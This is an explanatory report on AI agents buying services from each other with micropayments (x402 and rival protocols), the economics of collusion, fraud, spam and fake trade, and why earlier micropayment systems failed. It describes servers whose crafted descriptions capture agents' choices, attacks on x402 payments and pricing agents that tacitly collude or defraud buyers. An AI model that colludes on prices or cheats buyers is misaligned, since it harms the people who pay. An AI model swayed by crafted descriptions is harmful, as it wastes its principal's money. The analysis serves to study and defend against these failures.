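# What goes wrong when AI agents trade services with each other for money

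## How software agents buy services from one another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Since 2025, a growing number of agents have been able to pay for things. An agent compiling a report on a company might buy the company's filings from one website, send them to a paid translation service and rent computing time, all within a minute. The agent spends money that belongs to its principal, the person or firm it works for. The seller is usually a web service that other programs call directly, sometimes with another AI agent behind it.

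Many of these purchases are micropayments, which are so small (from a fraction of a cent to about a dollar) that ordinary card fees would take much of the money. Stripe's *Machine payments*, the payment company's guide for sellers, lists a minimum of 50 cents for an agent that pays by card and one cent for an agent that pays in stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency. So agents mostly use stablecoins for their smallest purchases, mainly USDC, which tracks the US dollar.

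### One purchase, for one cent

An agent that needs the text of a web page it cannot read might, for example, pay a seller $0.01 to fetch ("scrape") the page. The two can trade through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. It is named after the web's reply code 402, "Payment Required", which is from the same list as 404 (page not found) but was hardly used for decades. Under x402, a server answers a request with that code and a price, and the buyer's software pays and sends the request again.

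An agent first has to find a seller, often in a directory. Coinbase's directory, the Bazaar, lists more than 23,000 paid services. According to Coinbase's *Get discovered (Bazaar)*, the directory has no registration form. It adds a service after one successful paid call, which the guide tells sellers to make themselves, and then ranks it by recent use and the quality of its description. An agent that picks a bad seller at this stage will lose money later.

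The agent then sends its request, and the server returns code 402 with the price, the token, the address to pay and a time limit. In the sample reply in *x402 Specification v2*, the price is 10,000 of USDC's smallest units, which is one cent, and the time limit is 60 seconds. If the agent decides not to pay at this point, the seller has only sent one short message.

If the agent accepts, its wallet signs an authorization that states the payer, the payee, the exact amount and the period of validity, and includes a random number that stops anyone from cashing it twice. One bad signature can therefore cost the principal no more than the stated amount, here one cent, but the authorization doesn't limit how many times the agent can sign. The specification leaves the buyer's budget management out of scope, so whoever builds the agent or its wallet has to set any limit on total spending.

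The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached, and the seller passes the authorization to a facilitator. This is a service that checks an x402 payment, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough money and that the amount and payee match the quote. It also simulates the transfer. According to Cloudflare's developer documentation, the facilitator never holds the money, and Coinbase's *FAQ* adds that a payment with altered details would fail the signature check. These safeguards protect the buyer from theft but do less for the seller, who has only the facilitator's word that the payment is good.

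According to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the seller then scrapes the page before any money has moved. The facilitator has just checked the buyer's balance, but the wallet may have emptied since, in which case the seller has done the work for nothing. The seller can still withhold the result until payment goes through, though some deliver as soon as the check succeeds. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, ran more than 25,000 payment requests through test systems and found that up to 5.18% of these early deliveries went unpaid with an honest facilitator, and all of them with a dishonest one. They also got a live seller to deliver 248 times for a single payment. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a security analysis of facilitators in actual use, found widespread breaches of x402's basic rules.

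Once the work is done, the facilitator submits the authorization and the blockchain records a transfer of one cent from buyer to seller. This transfer, called a settlement, takes about a second. The facilitator pays for it in gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type blockchains measure and charge for computation. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of roughly a quarter of a cent per payment on Base, the main network for x402. That would be a large fee on a one-cent sale if the buyer or seller had to pay it. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* lists a seller fee of a tenth of a cent per transaction, after 1,000 free transactions a month. If the fees don't cover the gas, the facilitator pays the difference.

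Finally, the server returns the text of the page with a receipt. If the text is blank, stale or made up, the buyer's principal bears the loss. The payment is irreversible, so the money comes back only if the seller chooses to send a new transfer. There is no card issuer to handle a dispute, and hardly anyone would dispute one cent, but a seller who cheats a million times at that price takes $10,000. The buyer can also pay and get nothing through no fault of the seller. Li and colleagues showed that, in one variant of x402, an outsider who sees the authorization can submit it before the facilitator does. The buyer is still charged, but the server returns "Payment Required".

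### The other payment systems

Several other systems with different purposes have appeared alongside x402. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Stripe's *MPP* describes the same exchange as in x402, a 402 reply followed by a paid retry, except that the seller can take cards as well as stablecoins. MPP also offers sessions, in which charges of less than a cent add up through a payment channel (a shared deposit) before being settled. Google's AP2 is mainly a way to prove permission, using "mandates" signed by the user that record what the agent may buy and on what terms. As Jiang, Yu and colleagues explain in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) of OpenAI and Stripe takes an agent through a merchant's existing checkout, with a payment token that works only for a set amount, merchant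 and checkout session. Under Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, a business approves a spending limit once, the agent pays with vouchers that stay off the blockchain, and sellers redeem these in batches for stablecoin or ordinary currency. Mastercard also advertises guaranteed settlement, which should protect sellers from working unpaid.

It is hard to say how much these systems compete. In April, Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 as one of at least two standards competing for the same role. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new foundation had taken over x402. The new foundation's 40 members included Stripe, Google and Mastercard, which all have protocols or products of their own. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard built its tool on x402. x402 is especially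 useful as a source of evidence because it is the only one of these protocols whose payments outsiders can observe in large numbers on a public blockchain.

### What differs from a person shopping

Software agents can make many small purchases from one another in a short time. At a cent per call, ten dollars buys 1,000 calls, which an agent can make in about 17 minutes at one second each. A person who took ten seconds to approve each call would need almost three hours. In The Block's *Mastercard unveils Agent Pay for Machines to support autonomous AI transactions*, Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, predicts trade at "very high volumes, very small values, very fast".

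Normally no person is involved at the moment of payment. People approve a budget and the agent decides how to divide it. Roberts gives the example of a granola-bar maker who hands an agent $400 for an advertising campaign, which the agent spends on images, music and a script as well as the advertisements. Consumer shopping may stay different for some time, since Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, finds that many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. That click gives some protection, because people tend to notice when they are about to pay for the same thing many times over.

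Creating a new identity also costs almost nothing. x402 requires no account, and a new wallet is little more than a new cryptographic key. One operator can control many paying wallets and many receiving addresses, and Ling and colleagues stress that the blockchain does not record who controls a payment. This makes Sybil attacks possible, in which one party poses as many. Bans and bad reviews are much less effective against a seller who can return under a new name within seconds.

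The last difference, and the one with the least precedent in human markets, is that agents working for rival firms may well run the same language model, because a handful of companies supply the leading ones. Human shoppers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A sales pitch that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. Li and colleagues found that a single server with a specially written description could capture up to 71.8% of agents' choices in their tests, and that five fake servers together could capture 60.2%. Two sellers running the same model might also arrive at the same high price without communicating.

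### When the market fails and no agent does

Here, a market-level failure is harm that comes from the interaction of many agents and can occur even if each does exactly what its principal told it to do. Suppose twenty scraping services each run an agent instructed to maximize profit. Each agent learns that the others match any price cut, so none of them cuts, and every buyer pays three cents for a service that would cost one cent under competition. None of the agents has malfunctioned, and more capable ones might well make the problem worse. By contrast, an agent that misreads a price and pays $100 for a one-cent scrape has made an individual mistake that a better agent would avoid.

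One way to tell the two apart is to imagine repairing each agent in turn and ask whether the harm would remain. Most harm from faults in payment software would not. Jiang and colleagues found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across x402, MPP, AP2 and ACP, and they could write a small extra rule to remove each violation they retained. The twenty scraping services, by contrast, have no faulty code to correct. An agent can also work exactly as its principal told it to and still be dishonest, for example by carrying out a fraud for its owner.

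Six such failures recur. In collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level, either by explicit agreement (a cartel) or because each expects the others to punish a price cut (tacit collusion). In a price collapse, sellers undercut one another until the price no longer covers the cost of decent service, and the decent sellers leave. Spam is messages, listings or transactions that someone sends in bulk because they are less of a burden to the sender than to everyone else. In fake trade, or wash trading, one party controls both sides of a trade to look busy, and a directory that ranks services by use gives sellers an obvious motive to do this. In runaway spending, purchases trigger further purchases and the bill grows before any person looks at it. When two agents keep triggering each other's purchases, the problem goes beyond the simple mistake of one agent stuck in a loop. In exploitation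 of weaker agents, those with better models or better information repeatedly take money from the others, and the losing principals may never find out that they overpaid.

The evidence on all six failures is patchy, and the order in which to consider it matters. Economic theory comes first because it gives the conditions under which each failure should appear, and so what to look for. Records of deployed payment systems come next and show what people and programs have done with real money. But a blockchain shows wallets, not their owners or motives, and the trade is still small. Ling and colleagues could only narrow the independent part of x402 trade on Base to between about $188,000 and $20.3 million over 280 days. Field studies of pricing algorithms cover much bigger markets with real customers, though the software is mostly older and simpler than a language model. Controlled experiments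 can isolate a cause, but in invented markets with only a few agents. Simulations add cartels, fraudsters and larger numbers of agents, but depend more on their designers' assumptions. Case reports come last. They describe real losses, but people write up the spectacular ones, so the reports are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

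## What economic theory predicts

Economists developed most of the theory that bears on trade between agents decades ago, for markets such as railways and used cars. It assumes that buyers and sellers know what they want and choose accordingly, which may fit software better than people. However, Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that developers can't be sure what goal an AI agent has learned to pursue. The models below are therefore best read as describing what competent agents would do if they pursued their principals' profit.

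### When sellers can keep a price high

Suppose two scraping services sell the same pages, and each page costs a service one cent to fetch. Buyers' agents order 1,000 pages a minute from whichever service is cheaper. Competition would push the price down to one cent. If both services charged three cents, they would split the orders and each make a profit of $10 a minute. Either could charge 2.99 cents instead, take all the orders and make almost $20 in that minute. The other would then drop its price to one cent, and neither would make any profit from the next minute on.

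Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller cares about the later minutes. Economists measure this with the discount factor, d, which is the value today of one dollar of profit that arrives a period later. Call the profit per period from keeping to the high price C, the profit from undercutting for one period U, and the profit under competition N. Keeping to the high price forever is worth

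C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

while undercutting is worth U now and N in every later period:

U + dN / (1 − d)

The seller keeps to the high price if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for collusion:

d ≥ (U − C) / (U − N)

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive this condition for two sellers whose products differ somewhat. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work out the simpler case of n identical sellers of one good. In that case, each colluding seller gets 1/n of the total profit, a seller who undercuts the others briefly gets nearly all of it, and competing sellers make no profit, so the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n. The numbers for the scraping services are as follows.

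| Sellers | Each seller's profit per minute at three cents | Profit from undercutting for one minute | Lowest d at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | almost $20 | 0.5 |
| 5 | $4 | almost $20 | 0.8 |
| 10 | $2 | almost $20 | 0.9 |

More sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share of the profit to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others. But how often sellers can change their prices matters far more. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller who reprices once a year has a d of 0.91, just enough for a market of ten. A seller who reprices every minute has a d of about 0.9999998, because a dollar in a minute is worth almost as much as a dollar now. By the formula, more than five million sellers could then hold the price at three cents. This is not a forecast, but it means that impatience does little to limit collusion among sellers who reprice this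 often, so any real limit has to come from the model's other assumptions.

Small, frequent purchases also make it easier for sellers to collude. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government buys vaccines in bulk to undo collusion, since suppliers then compete rarely and for large stakes. When an agent buys pages one at a time, sellers compete often and for small stakes.

### Hidden prices, impatient rivals and newcomers

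The model assumes that sellers see a price cut at once. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that the main obstacle to collusion is the secret discount, but he showed that discounts to many small buyers rarely stay secret. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 and is almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work best against small buyers, and nearly every buyer in a micropayment market is small. He also expected it to work well against governments, because they publish the bids they receive. x402 prices are nearly as public, because a server quotes its price to callers before they pay and the blockchain records the amount. However, a server can still quote different prices to different callers, and systems that settle in batches, such as Mastercard's,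 hide the individual payments.

Missing some of each other's price cuts does little to stop fast sellers from colluding. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a seller notices a cut with probability q, and two sellers of one good can sustain collusion if their discount factor d is at least 1/(1 + q).

A 10% chance of detection raises the requirement from 0.5 to 0.91, and a 1% chance raises it to 0.99. Sellers who reprice every minute easily meet both thresholds.

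False alarms are a bigger problem for them. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies sellers who face uncertain demand and can't tell whether weak demand or cheating caused their low sales. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simple version in which each seller sees only its own sales and demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A seller with no sales has to start a price war even if nobody has cheated, because otherwise everyone would cheat and claim that demand had vanished. These wars reduce the profit from collusion. If demand vanishes in more than half of all periods, collusion is impossible however patient the sellers are.

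When sellers can't see each other's prices, reacting quickly can make collusion harder. Suppose buyers order one page every two minutes on average, at random times. About 61% of minutes then pass without an order, so an empty minute is almost no evidence of cheating, whereas an empty hour would be very suspicious. The 2010 *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* makes the same point with a die: if you expect to lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 of 50 could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 is very unlikely to be. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that two firms can't collude at all if they react quickly to a continuous stream of noisy news about their total output. The firms would start price wars on weak evidence so often that they would lose the gains from colluding. The paper's example is the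 cartel in lysine, an amino acid, which failed while it watched only the market price and then switched to collecting each member's output every month. The proof concerns firms that choose quantities, so it applies only loosely to scraping services, and only where prices are hidden. Where everyone can see every price, fast repricing helps collusion.

Unequal patience also makes a high price harder to sustain. Every seller has to meet the condition, as Keppo and colleagues stress, so a single short-sighted seller is enough to bring the price down. An AI agent's patience depends partly on its instructions. If its principal tells it to maximize today's revenue, it behaves as if d were close to zero. A later section covers experiments with pricing agents that test this directly.

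Easy entry may be the strongest check on high prices. Ivaldi and colleagues consider an outsider who, with some probability, enters for one period and sells at cost. If that happens in nine periods out of ten, two established sellers need a d of about 0.91 to keep prices high the rest of the time. Fast sellers could manage that, but they would share a high price in only one period out of ten. New x402 sellers need little more than a server and a wallet, so high prices should attract them quickly. It's less clear that they would undercut the existing sellers. If a newcomer runs the same language model as the others and matches their price of three cents, buyers still pay three cents and more sellers share the orders.

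### Why the theory does not predict collusion

Sellers who meet the condition can collude, but they can also compete. If every seller expects the others to charge one cent, each does best by charging one cent too, however patient they are. Prices of two or three cents could also last. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory "does not predict which of these equilibria will emerge".

To collude, sellers who can't talk to each other also have to settle on a high price. Harrington's *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (2011) models sellers who all know that rivals will match a price rise but don't know who should lead or how far to go. Their price settles above the competitive level but below the best one they could have sustained. Copies of one language model might coordinate on a high price more easily than unrelated sellers do, because they tend to reason alike.

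Software agents can also collude in a way people can't, by reading each other's source code, as Hadfield and Koh discuss. Two sellers could each run a program that charges three cents if the rival's code is identical to its own and one cent otherwise. Neither would gain by switching to another program, because the rival would then charge one cent. The high price holds even if the sellers meet only once, so it doesn't depend on the discount factor. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that a company could sell pricing agents precisely because they keep prices high when they meet one another. This seems more realistic for now, since sellers on x402 don't normally publish their code.

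### Hidden quality and cheap names

So far every page has been equally good. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", named after the slang for a bad used car, explains what happens when buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Suppose that nine of twenty scraping services are honest and eleven return made-up text. A real page is worth three cents to a buyer and a fake one is worth nothing, so buyers will pay at most 1.35 cents for a page from a random service. Four of the honest services take extra care with difficult pages and spend 1.5 cents on each. They can't cover their costs, so they leave. Now only five of the sixteen remaining services are honest, and a random page is worth 0.94 cents. The other five honest services spend one cent to fetch an ordinary page, so they leave too. The price collapses and only the fraudulent services remain, even though a real page is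 worth more to buyers than it costs an honest service to fetch.

Reputation is the usual remedy. Buyers eventually find out that the text was fake, and they can warn others. This works if sellers can't escape a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can escape one by changing their name, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*.

Suppose pages now sell for two cents. An honest service makes one cent on each page, and a cheat, which fetches nothing, makes two. Buyers expose a cheat after 100 sales. If names are permanent, the cheat makes $2 in total, while an honest service that sells 10,000 pages makes $100. If new names are free, the cheat can use 100 of them to sell the same 10,000 pages and make $200.

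An entry fee of $1.02 per name would reverse this. The cheat pays it 100 times and keeps $98, while the honest service pays it once and keeps $98.98. But an honest newcomer has to sell 102 pages to earn back the fee, and one that expects to sell only 80 will stay out. A refundable deposit of the same size is cheaper for honest sellers, who lose only the interest. But someone has to decide which complaints are true, and a dishonest buyer could threaten to complain.

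The size of the deposit needed also depends on how quickly buyers catch a cheat. If it takes 10,000 sales, the deposit has to exceed $100. At one sale per second, a cheat makes that many sales in under three hours. Large deposits can also make collusion easier, because they keep out newcomers who might have undercut the colluding group.

Buyers can manage without a fee if they treat every newcomer badly, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Suppose they pay an unknown service only 0.9 cents for each of its first 100 pages. A service that cheats on every page and keeps changing its name makes at most $90 on 10,000 pages. It makes $95 if it behaves honestly for the first 100 pages under each name and cheats for the next 100. An honest service makes $98.90, but it loses money on every page until it has a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation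 than this in a large population whose members meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Under those assumptions, newcomers will face distrust as long as names are easy to replace.

A cheat can also fake its record by posing as its own customers. John Douceur named the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper, where he argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can practically always pose as many. In the scraping market, the cheat can buy its own first 100 pages from wallets it controls. The money comes back to it, so the record costs only the transaction fees, which total ten cents at Coinbase's listed fee of a tenth of a cent each. The cheat then sells 100 fakes to real customers at the full price for $2, a profit of $1.90. Repeating this under 100 names earns $190 on 10,000 real sales. Paying dues therefore no longer deters cheats unless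 buyers can tell real customers from invented ones. A later section covers simulations of such sellers.

Proposals for agent markets therefore tend to bring back some authority. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests signed credentials, which a marketplace could use, for example, to vouch for a seller's completed sales. A buyer would accept one only if it trusted the marketplace. The paper also suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, mainly to stop people from claiming shared resources many times over. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a legally responsible person or firm. But they note that permanent records have drawbacks, since an agent might break a contract by accident, and buyers might favor a few sellers with long histories and overlook good newcomers.

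### Messages that cost the sender too little

Spam doesn't require anyone to be deceived about quality. A sender keeps sending as long as

chance of success × prize > the sender's own cost

A seller deciding whether to send offers doesn't count the cost to everyone else. Suppose a seller's agent sends offers to buyers' agents at a hundredth of a cent each. One offer in 10,000 leads to a sale, which brings $2 in profit. A million offers cost $100 to send and earn $200, so the seller sends them. If each recipient spends a tenth of a cent to have a language model read the offer, the recipients together spend $1,000.

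Competition among senders makes the problem worse. As more senders join, each offer's chance of success falls, and they stop adding offers only when that chance reaches one in 20,000. At that point even the senders make no profit, but recipients still have to read every offer. Filters help, although they also lower the chance of success for honest offers.

Requiring senders to pay the recipient would add the missing cost to the inequality. At a tenth of a cent per offer, sending would be profitable only if at least one offer in about 1,800 succeeded. Micropayments are well suited to such charges, and the same systems that make mass sending possible could make it expensive, but they don't do so automatically. Under x402, a caller can ask for a price without paying, and a facilitator that covers the gas removes one of the costs that would otherwise deter senders. Automated traders on cheap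 blockchains, discussed in a later section, show how much traffic can result.

Fake trade follows the same rule. A service might pay $1 in fees to buy from itself 1,000 times. If that raises its rank in a directory enough to bring in 200 more sales, at a cent of profit each, it comes out $1 ahead. Its rivals lose most of those sales and have the same reason to fake purchases too. If they all do, the ranking ends up roughly where it started and every service has paid the fees.

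### The case that agents improve markets

Agents should also remove one of the oldest reasons for high prices, the effort of comparing them. A person whose time is worth $20 an hour spends more than five cents' worth of it on a ten-second price check, so checking a rival's price to save two cents isn't worthwhile. Sellers can therefore charge slightly more than a rival without losing that buyer. They lose this advantage when an agent can compare twenty prices for a small fraction of a cent. Hadfield and Koh expect lower search costs and better-informed buyers to intensify competition and bring markets closer to the textbook ideal in which every possible gain from trade is realized.

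When buyers are alert, more of them notice a lower price and switch. In the condition for collusion, this increases U, the profit from undercutting, so sellers are more tempted to cheat on a collusive price. But sellers' agents can compare prices just as easily, so they notice the cut and respond within a minute. Better search therefore helps buyers most where sellers are slow to react, or where new sellers keep arriving and undercutting the rest.

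Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what people want and what their agents buy changes demand enough to lower prices, and consumers can end up better off despite the agents' mistakes. But prices stay informative only if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. These conditions don't hold when the agents are copies of one model that all favor the same marketplace.

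Easier search may also fail to produce better matches. In a model by Liang, which Hadfield and Koh summarize, AI copies of people search an unlimited pool of other copies for a partner. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors in the copies make the resulting match worse than one found by meeting just two people in person. Hadfield and Koh also ask, without answering, whether large numbers of searching agents could cause enough congestion to cancel out the benefits of easier search.

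In bargaining, a principal usually does better with an agent that is less desperate for a deal, and such an agent is easy to build in software. If both sides use one, they may lose deals that would have benefited both. Where agents differ in ability, Tomašev and colleagues expect the better ones to win more often, and across far more negotiations than people could conduct. Their principals can then afford still better agents. This is the theoretical reason to expect stronger agents to exploit weaker ones, though the extent depends on how much they differ in ability.

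### When fast trading spills over

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind write mainly about designing agent markets that people can steer. One danger they discuss is that a crisis in such a market could spread beyond it. They call an agent economy "permeable" if events in it can affect the human economy and vice versa. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have turned a fall in US share prices into a sudden collapse. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and cite research that found automated traders unable to absorb the wave of selling.

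Runaway spending could occur when agents that are hired go on to hire others. If each purchase leads to 0.9 further purchases on average, one order results in about ten purchases in all, counting the first. If the average is 1.1, only the agents' budgets limit the expected total. A small increase in how readily agents hire one another could therefore turn a modest bill into a very large one.

Extending this to the wider economy relies on analogy, and x402 trade is still far too small to disrupt that economy. The danger would grow as agents trade more and gain access to more money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash would be partly contained. They admit that a completely sealed market would be useless, and they note that no single company or government controls how permeable the boundary between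 the two economies is. The boundary is already permeable for agents that pay in a dollar stablecoin such as USDC.

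## Why earlier micropayment systems found few users

The models in the previous section assume that a market in one-cent services exists. Companies have tried to create one since the mid-1990s. In 1998, the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen predicted that most sites without ordinary products to sell would move to micropayments in less than two years, according to *MilliCent* (2021), a post on DSHR's Blog. Instead, most people ignored these systems. Whether agents will trade on a large scale depends partly on why that happened, and on whether the same problems would arise with software doing the buying.

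### Coins, scrip and hash chains

Customers of eCash, from David Chaum's company DigiCash, withdrew electronic coins from a bank and kept them on a computer. The bank signed each coin without seeing its serial number, so it couldn't later tell who had spent the coin. It had to check every coin at the moment of payment to stop anyone from spending a copy. Even a purchase of a few cents needed an authorization much like a card payment's, as one consultant complained in American Banker's *Bankrupt Digicash to Seek Financing, New Allies*.

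Millicent, from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, removed that check. *The Millicent Protocol for Inexpensive Electronic Commerce*, by Glassman, Manasse and colleagues, describes a currency called scrip, which is valid at only one seller. A customer buys a few dollars' worth of general scrip from a broker and exchanges some of it for a particular seller's. The seller uses a secret key to confirm that the scrip is genuine, looks up its number in a list of spent scrip, and returns new scrip as change. No third party takes part in the purchase. One server could check about 1,000 requests a second, and the designers thought prices as low as a tenth of a cent were practical. Customers who got nothing for their money would complain to the broker, and brokers would drop sellers who drew too many complaints, a role that nobody fills in x402.

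PayWord cut the work further for customers who buy repeatedly from one seller. The cryptographers Rivest and Shamir, in *PayWord and MicroMint*, built it on a hash function, h, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To prepare for up to 1,000 one-cent purchases, the customer's software picks a random number, w₁₀₀₀, and works backward:

w₉₉₉ = h(w₁₀₀₀), w₉₉₈ = h(w₉₉₉), …, w₀ = h(w₁)

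The software signs w₀, sends it to the seller, and then pays for the first page by revealing w₁, for the second by revealing w₂, and so on. The seller applies h to each new number and checks that the result is the previous one. Since nobody can run h in reverse, the seller can't work out the next number and claim a cent that the customer never paid. At the end of the day, the seller sends a broker only the last number it received, say w₃₀₀. The broker applies h 300 times, gets w₀, and pays the seller $3.

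A single signature then covers 300 payments. This mattered because Rivest and Shamir estimated that computing a hash was about 10,000 times faster than making a signature. MPP's sessions save on settlement in a similar way. Rivest and Shamir were not very worried about small losses. They compared losing a micropayment to losing a nickel in a candy machine, and they expected customers to shun sellers who cheated. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent, which can make a thousand small payments before anyone checks.

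### What became of them

The only US bank to offer ECash ended its trial in September 1998, and DigiCash, the company that developed ECash, went bankrupt the same year. After three years, the trial had 5,000 customers and 300 merchants, according to *Bank ends electronic cash trial* (D'Amico, 1998). American Banker reported that the customers together held "significantly less" than $100,000, or under $20 each on average. *Second generation micropayment systems* (Párhonyi, Nieuwenhuis and Pras) lists an $11 setup fee and a $1 monthly fee on top of transaction costs, so a customer paid at least $23 in the first year to make small payments.

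Millicent began a trial in 1997 with 7,000 customers and 24 merchants. Its first commercial version opened in Japan with a first-year revenue target of about $1.2 million. Nine of the 15 shops that had reportedly signed up were open, according to InternetNews' *Japan Opens First MilliCent E-Commerce Site*. Steve Crocker, who helped design a rival system at CyberCash around 1995, wrote of that system on a mailing list, "We didn't get much uptake" (Crocker, *History of the Economics of the Internet*, 2026). PayWord was a published design, not a business, so its history provides no evidence about demand.

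People at the time mostly blamed credit cards. Mercantile, the bank that ended the ECash trial, said customers had lost their fear of using cards online, and InternetNews put cards' share of internet transactions at about 98%. But the systems also had faults of their own. ECash coins expired, so customers had to return unspent ones to the bank for replacement, and CyberCash took 15 to 20 seconds per payment. Some ECash pilots were deliberately small, according to American Banker's *Digicash Idea Finds New Life in More Flexible eCash*, and the banker behind the US trial said Mercantile hadn't wanted to spend money on expanding it. With so many possible causes, we can't tell from the low usage how much each one mattered. The cost of processing payments is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since Millicent had made that cost tiny and still found few users.

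Small payments did better once they became easier to make. Párhonyi and colleagues describe a later generation of systems that worked through ordinary web pages, including click&buy, which had more than three million customers in Europe by November 2004. Micropayment systems handled almost $50 million of online content sales that year, although subscriptions made up about 85% of the market. In *In Online World, Pocket Change Is Not Easily Spent*, Mitchell (2007) observed that micropayments had arrived largely unnoticed in closed systems such as Apple's iTunes. Bitpass, which offered prepaid accounts for buying online content, shut down. Digital Transactions' *Bitpass Shuts Down in Move That May Show Limits of Digital Market* took this as a sign of how small Bitpass's market was.

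Later attempts moved away from charging readers for each item. Blendle, a Dutch company that sold single newspaper articles, turned to subscriptions in 2019. Coil, which closed in 2023, charged readers a flat monthly fee and passed money to the websites they visited. The Brave browser pays people in tokens for viewing advertisements and lets them give the tokens to websites. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service, introduced in 2025, returns to charging per page, but it charges AI companies' crawlers instead of readers.

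Nearly all of this history concerns people deciding for themselves, so it can help explain why they didn't adopt micropayments, but it can't settle whether software will. Answering that requires checking which premises of those explanations depend on a human buyer.

### Deciding can cost more than paying

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, gave the best-known explanation in his 1999 paper *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*. He assumes that the payment technology costs nothing and asks what would still keep prices from becoming very small. A buyer has to judge the product's quality, guess what else the money might be needed for, and compare alternatives. This effort doesn't shrink in proportion to the price, and better payment technology doesn't reduce it. Below some price, then, deciding takes more effort than the product is worth. Szabo's example is the electricity bill. A household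 could calculate the cheapest mix of gas and electric heating, but it would earn the money saved faster by taking a second job.

The writer Clay Shirky made a blunter version of the argument in 2000. He argued that any price high enough to be worth charging is high enough to make the buyer think about it. Technology Liberation Front (2006) quotes him as saying that no purchase can be important enough to need a decision and yet "worth so little that that decision is automatic". On this view, the anxiety comes from having to decide, so a better interface cannot remove it.

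A software agent can evaluate each one-cent offer in a moment without human effort, though it still uses computation. If evaluating an offer costs a tenth of a cent, that adds 10% to a one-cent purchase, but it is ten times the price of a service that sells for a hundredth of a cent. Szabo's lower limit on prices is therefore much lower for agents than for people, but it still exists.

Szabo doubted that "intelligent agents" would solve the problem, because buyers would struggle to explain their tastes to a program and couldn't easily tell whether a program written by someone else served them or the seller. Language models have weakened the first objection, because people can now give instructions in ordinary language, and taste doesn't matter when an agent just needs the text of a web page. But the principal still has to know what to ask for. Szabo's blog, Unenumerated (2006), describes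 the hard part as "determining what the parties want in the first place". The second objection still stands, since agents in Li and colleagues' tests mostly chose one specially written description.

Checking the results can also cost more than the purchases. Szabo pointed out that a summary of tiny charges hides "salami frauds", which take a tiny amount from each of many customers, while a complete list is too long to read. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 pages for $10, and a person whose time is worth $25 an hour needs 30 seconds to check each page. Each check costs about 21 cents. If 1% of the pages are fake, 100 random checks have about a 63% chance of finding at least one fake, but they cost $21, more than twice the price of all the pages. A second program could check more cheaply, but if it runs the same model as the buyer, it may well miss the same fakes.

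Shirky also argued that free content drives out paid content, as Econlib (2003) reports. Once free versions are available, anyone who starts charging is at a disadvantage. The argument also applies when the buyer is an AI agent. An agent has no reason to pay for text it can find for free, and it can search more thoroughly than a person.

DSHR's Blog argues that readers' dislike of micropayments wasn't decisive, because readers also disliked advertisements and the choice belonged to the websites. Websites preferred advertising because, unlike micropayments, it didn't require readers to do anything. An agent that extracts a page's text gives advertisers no human attention, so a site with many such visitors has a new reason to charge, which may reduce the supply of free content.

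### Flat rates and bundles

In *The case against micropayments*, the mathematician Odlyzko (2003) relied less on the effort of deciding than on how people respond to prices. People will often pay extra to avoid being charged by use. When the internet provider AOL still charged by the hour, one customer complained of being cheated. AOL's chief executive found that a flat rate of $19.95 a month would cost her more, but she said she didn't care. AOL switched to flat pricing in 1996, and the average time online per subscriber tripled over the next year. Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that such a switch increases use by 50% to 200%.

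Hourly internet access isn't a micropayment, but AOL's experience is better evidence than the failure of ECash because AOL changed the price structure of a service people already used. The implications for agents are less clear. An agent presumably doesn't mind metered charges, but its principal still has a budget. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, found that libraries' readers limited their use under per-article charges partly because of "concern about exceeding some budget allocation". A firm that runs agents could easily have the same concern. Szabo adds that a flat fee protects anyone who delegates purchases, because the delegate can waste the seller's resources but not the customer's money.

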